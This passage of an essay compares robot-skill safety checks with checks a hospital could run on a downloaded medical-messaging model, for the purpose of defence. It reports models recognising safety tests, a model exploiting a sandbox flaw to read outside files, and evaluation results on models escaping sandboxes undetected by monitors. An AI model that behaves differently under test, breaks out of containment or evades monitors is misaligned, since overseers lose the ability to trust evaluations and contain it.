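Most of these are leading models that a hospital can't download, but downloadable models are catching up. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them. The hospital should assume its base model may be able to recognise tests too.

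The best remedy is to make the test as similar to real use as possible. In shadow mode, the assistant drafts replies to real incoming messages while staff answer the patients themselves, so nothing in the prompt distinguishes the trial from ordinary work. The hospital can also send the same 500 messages with and without a line announcing a safety test. Dangerous replies are too rare for a comparison of this size, so the hospital should compare something common, such as how often the assistant tells people to see a doctor. A large difference would be reason to distrust the other test results.

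### Permissions and filters in place of force limits

Run-time limits carry over least. The care company's gripper lock works because a sensor can measure load in newtons. No sensor can measure the danger of a sentence such as "Take two tablets tonight", which is good advice for one patient but could kill another.

The closest substitute is to restrict what the assistant can do. The hospital could let it save draft replies and read only the record of the patient it is replying to, and block it from sending messages, changing prescriptions or reaching the internet. Like the gripper lock, these restrictions don't depend on the model's judgement, but a nurse who approves drafts too quickly can still send a bad reply.

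Restrictions on software can also fail. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw its Mythos 5.1 model exploit a flaw in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the model, and read files outside it. The company rated the incident low in severity.

According to 凤凰网, AISI tested how often models could escape a simulated sandbox without being detected by a monitor that saw their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate for an unidentified newer model, code-named DERWENT, was 32%.

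These error rates are alarming for a monitor, but the conditions were unusually favourable to escape. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. If it attempted to escape in all the remaining runs, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, so a stricter sandbox probably also makes escapes easier to detect. A strict sandbox is practical for the message assistant because it needs very few permissions.

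Letting the monitor read the model's reasoning would help, though perhaps less than it used to, because models may now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. AISI found that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes.

An output filter checks the text a model produces. In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters trained to block information about dangerous weapons. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Those are good results, but the filters have probably changed since then, and weapons information is easier to define than bad medical advice.

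Suppose the hospital's assistant writes a dangerous reply once in 1,000 messages, and a filter catches 90% of dangerous replies while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. The filter would flag about 22 replies a day for a nurse to read, 20 of them harmless, and miss one dangerous reply every five days. That seems manageable, but the filter might catch less than 90% of dangerous replies if it uses the same base model as the assistant, because it could then make the same mistakes.

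Some checks don't need a neural network. An ordinary program could compare every dose in a reply with the patient's prescription and block the reply if any dose differs. It would catch the thousandfold levothyroxine error every time if it reads the units correctly. It would miss "you can skip your tablets until Monday", which contains no dose.

The hospital has more time to catch a mistake than the care company, which can't react once a robot drops a cup, because a patient has to read a message and then act on it. The hospital can hold non-urgent replies for an hour while staff or slower checks review them, and it can phone a patient if it discovers a mistake later.

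### Withdrawing weights that people have downloaded

If the adapter's publisher runs the model on its own servers and the hospital uses it over the internet, the publisher can withdraw a bad version from everyone at once. But it can also change the model after the hospital has tested it. Koc and colleagues cite a study of Amazon's Alexa skills that found developers changing the software behind a skill after Amazon had approved it. A hospital that uses a hosted model should have a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes.

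When the hospital downloads the weights, it controls its own copy. Nobody can change that copy without telling the hospital, and the hospital can switch it off or return to an earlier version within minutes. But the publisher can't do either for the hospital, and may not know that the hospital has a copy.

Removing the file from a store only stops new downloads from that store. ClawHavoc's malicious skills averaged about 209 installations each, and deleting a listing doesn't by itself delete those installed copies. Koc and colleagues also cite research that found malicious packages from PyPI, a public library of Python software, still available on mirror sites after their discovery.

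Adapters raise another difficulty because people modify them. A publisher could post the hash of a dangerous version so that users can check their files against it. But merging or compressing the adapter changes its hash, so a modified copy would no longer match the posted one. Provenance tests based on a model's answers could find some of these modified versions, but someone would have to run them.

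Waymo took 56 days to fix its school bus fault even though it owned every car. The publisher of a popular adapter may never reach everyone who uses it, but it can at least offer a mailing list for warnings. The hospital should refuse an adapter whose publisher has no way to contact its users.

The hospital also needs to record which version wrote each reply. If someone finds a fault after ten days, staff may need to check 20,000 patients' messages, and they should be able to search for the affected ones.

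### Does the robot comparison help?

A critic could argue that the comparison is fundamentally misleading because all the robot checks assume that the person installing the skill wants it to be safe. The care company runs a trial because it doesn't want to scald its residents. Someone who downloads a language model to write scam emails has no such reason to run one, and the victims don't get the chance. Checks by receivers can't protect people from a receiver who wants the harmful behaviour. Robots can be misused too, but each one costs money and works in one place, while a copy of a model costs almost nothing.

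The critic could add that AI developers learn little from the comparison. Signatures and version records originally came from software, and force limits, the most distinctive part of robot safety, transfer worst. Counting clean runs may even create false confidence, because it works best when the task is narrow and no users are hostile.

This is a strong objection to using robot checks as a policy for releasing powerful open models. Before any receiver gets involved, the developer must decide whether to publish such weights, and a trial run by the receiver can't settle that question.

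The comparison is much more useful for a hospital that wants a safe assistant. A light robot arm's test results obviously may not apply to a heavy one. It is easy to overlook the same problem with a language model, because the file loads and the replies read well. In the hospital's case, asking how the system about to run differed from the tested one would have exposed the new base model, the 4-bit weights and the absence of children from the tests. The separate safety gate carries over too, since a thousand helpful replies don't make up for one that tells a patient to take a fatal dose.

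| Check | Robot version | Weights version | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Sensors, motors, controller, payload | Base version, prompt format, tools, compression | Whether the model suits the people who will use it |
| Origin | Hash, signature, training record | The same | Trusted or compromised publishers can still supply harmful weights |
| Receiver-side trial | Supervised runs on the receiver's robots | Replies to real messages in shadow mode | Open-ended requests, hostile users and recognised tests |
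| Run-time limits | Distance, force, gripper lock | Restricted permissions, output filters, delayed sending | No measurable limit covers harmful advice |
| Withdrawal | Rollback across a fleet | Immediate for hosted models | Downloaded and modified copies stay in use |
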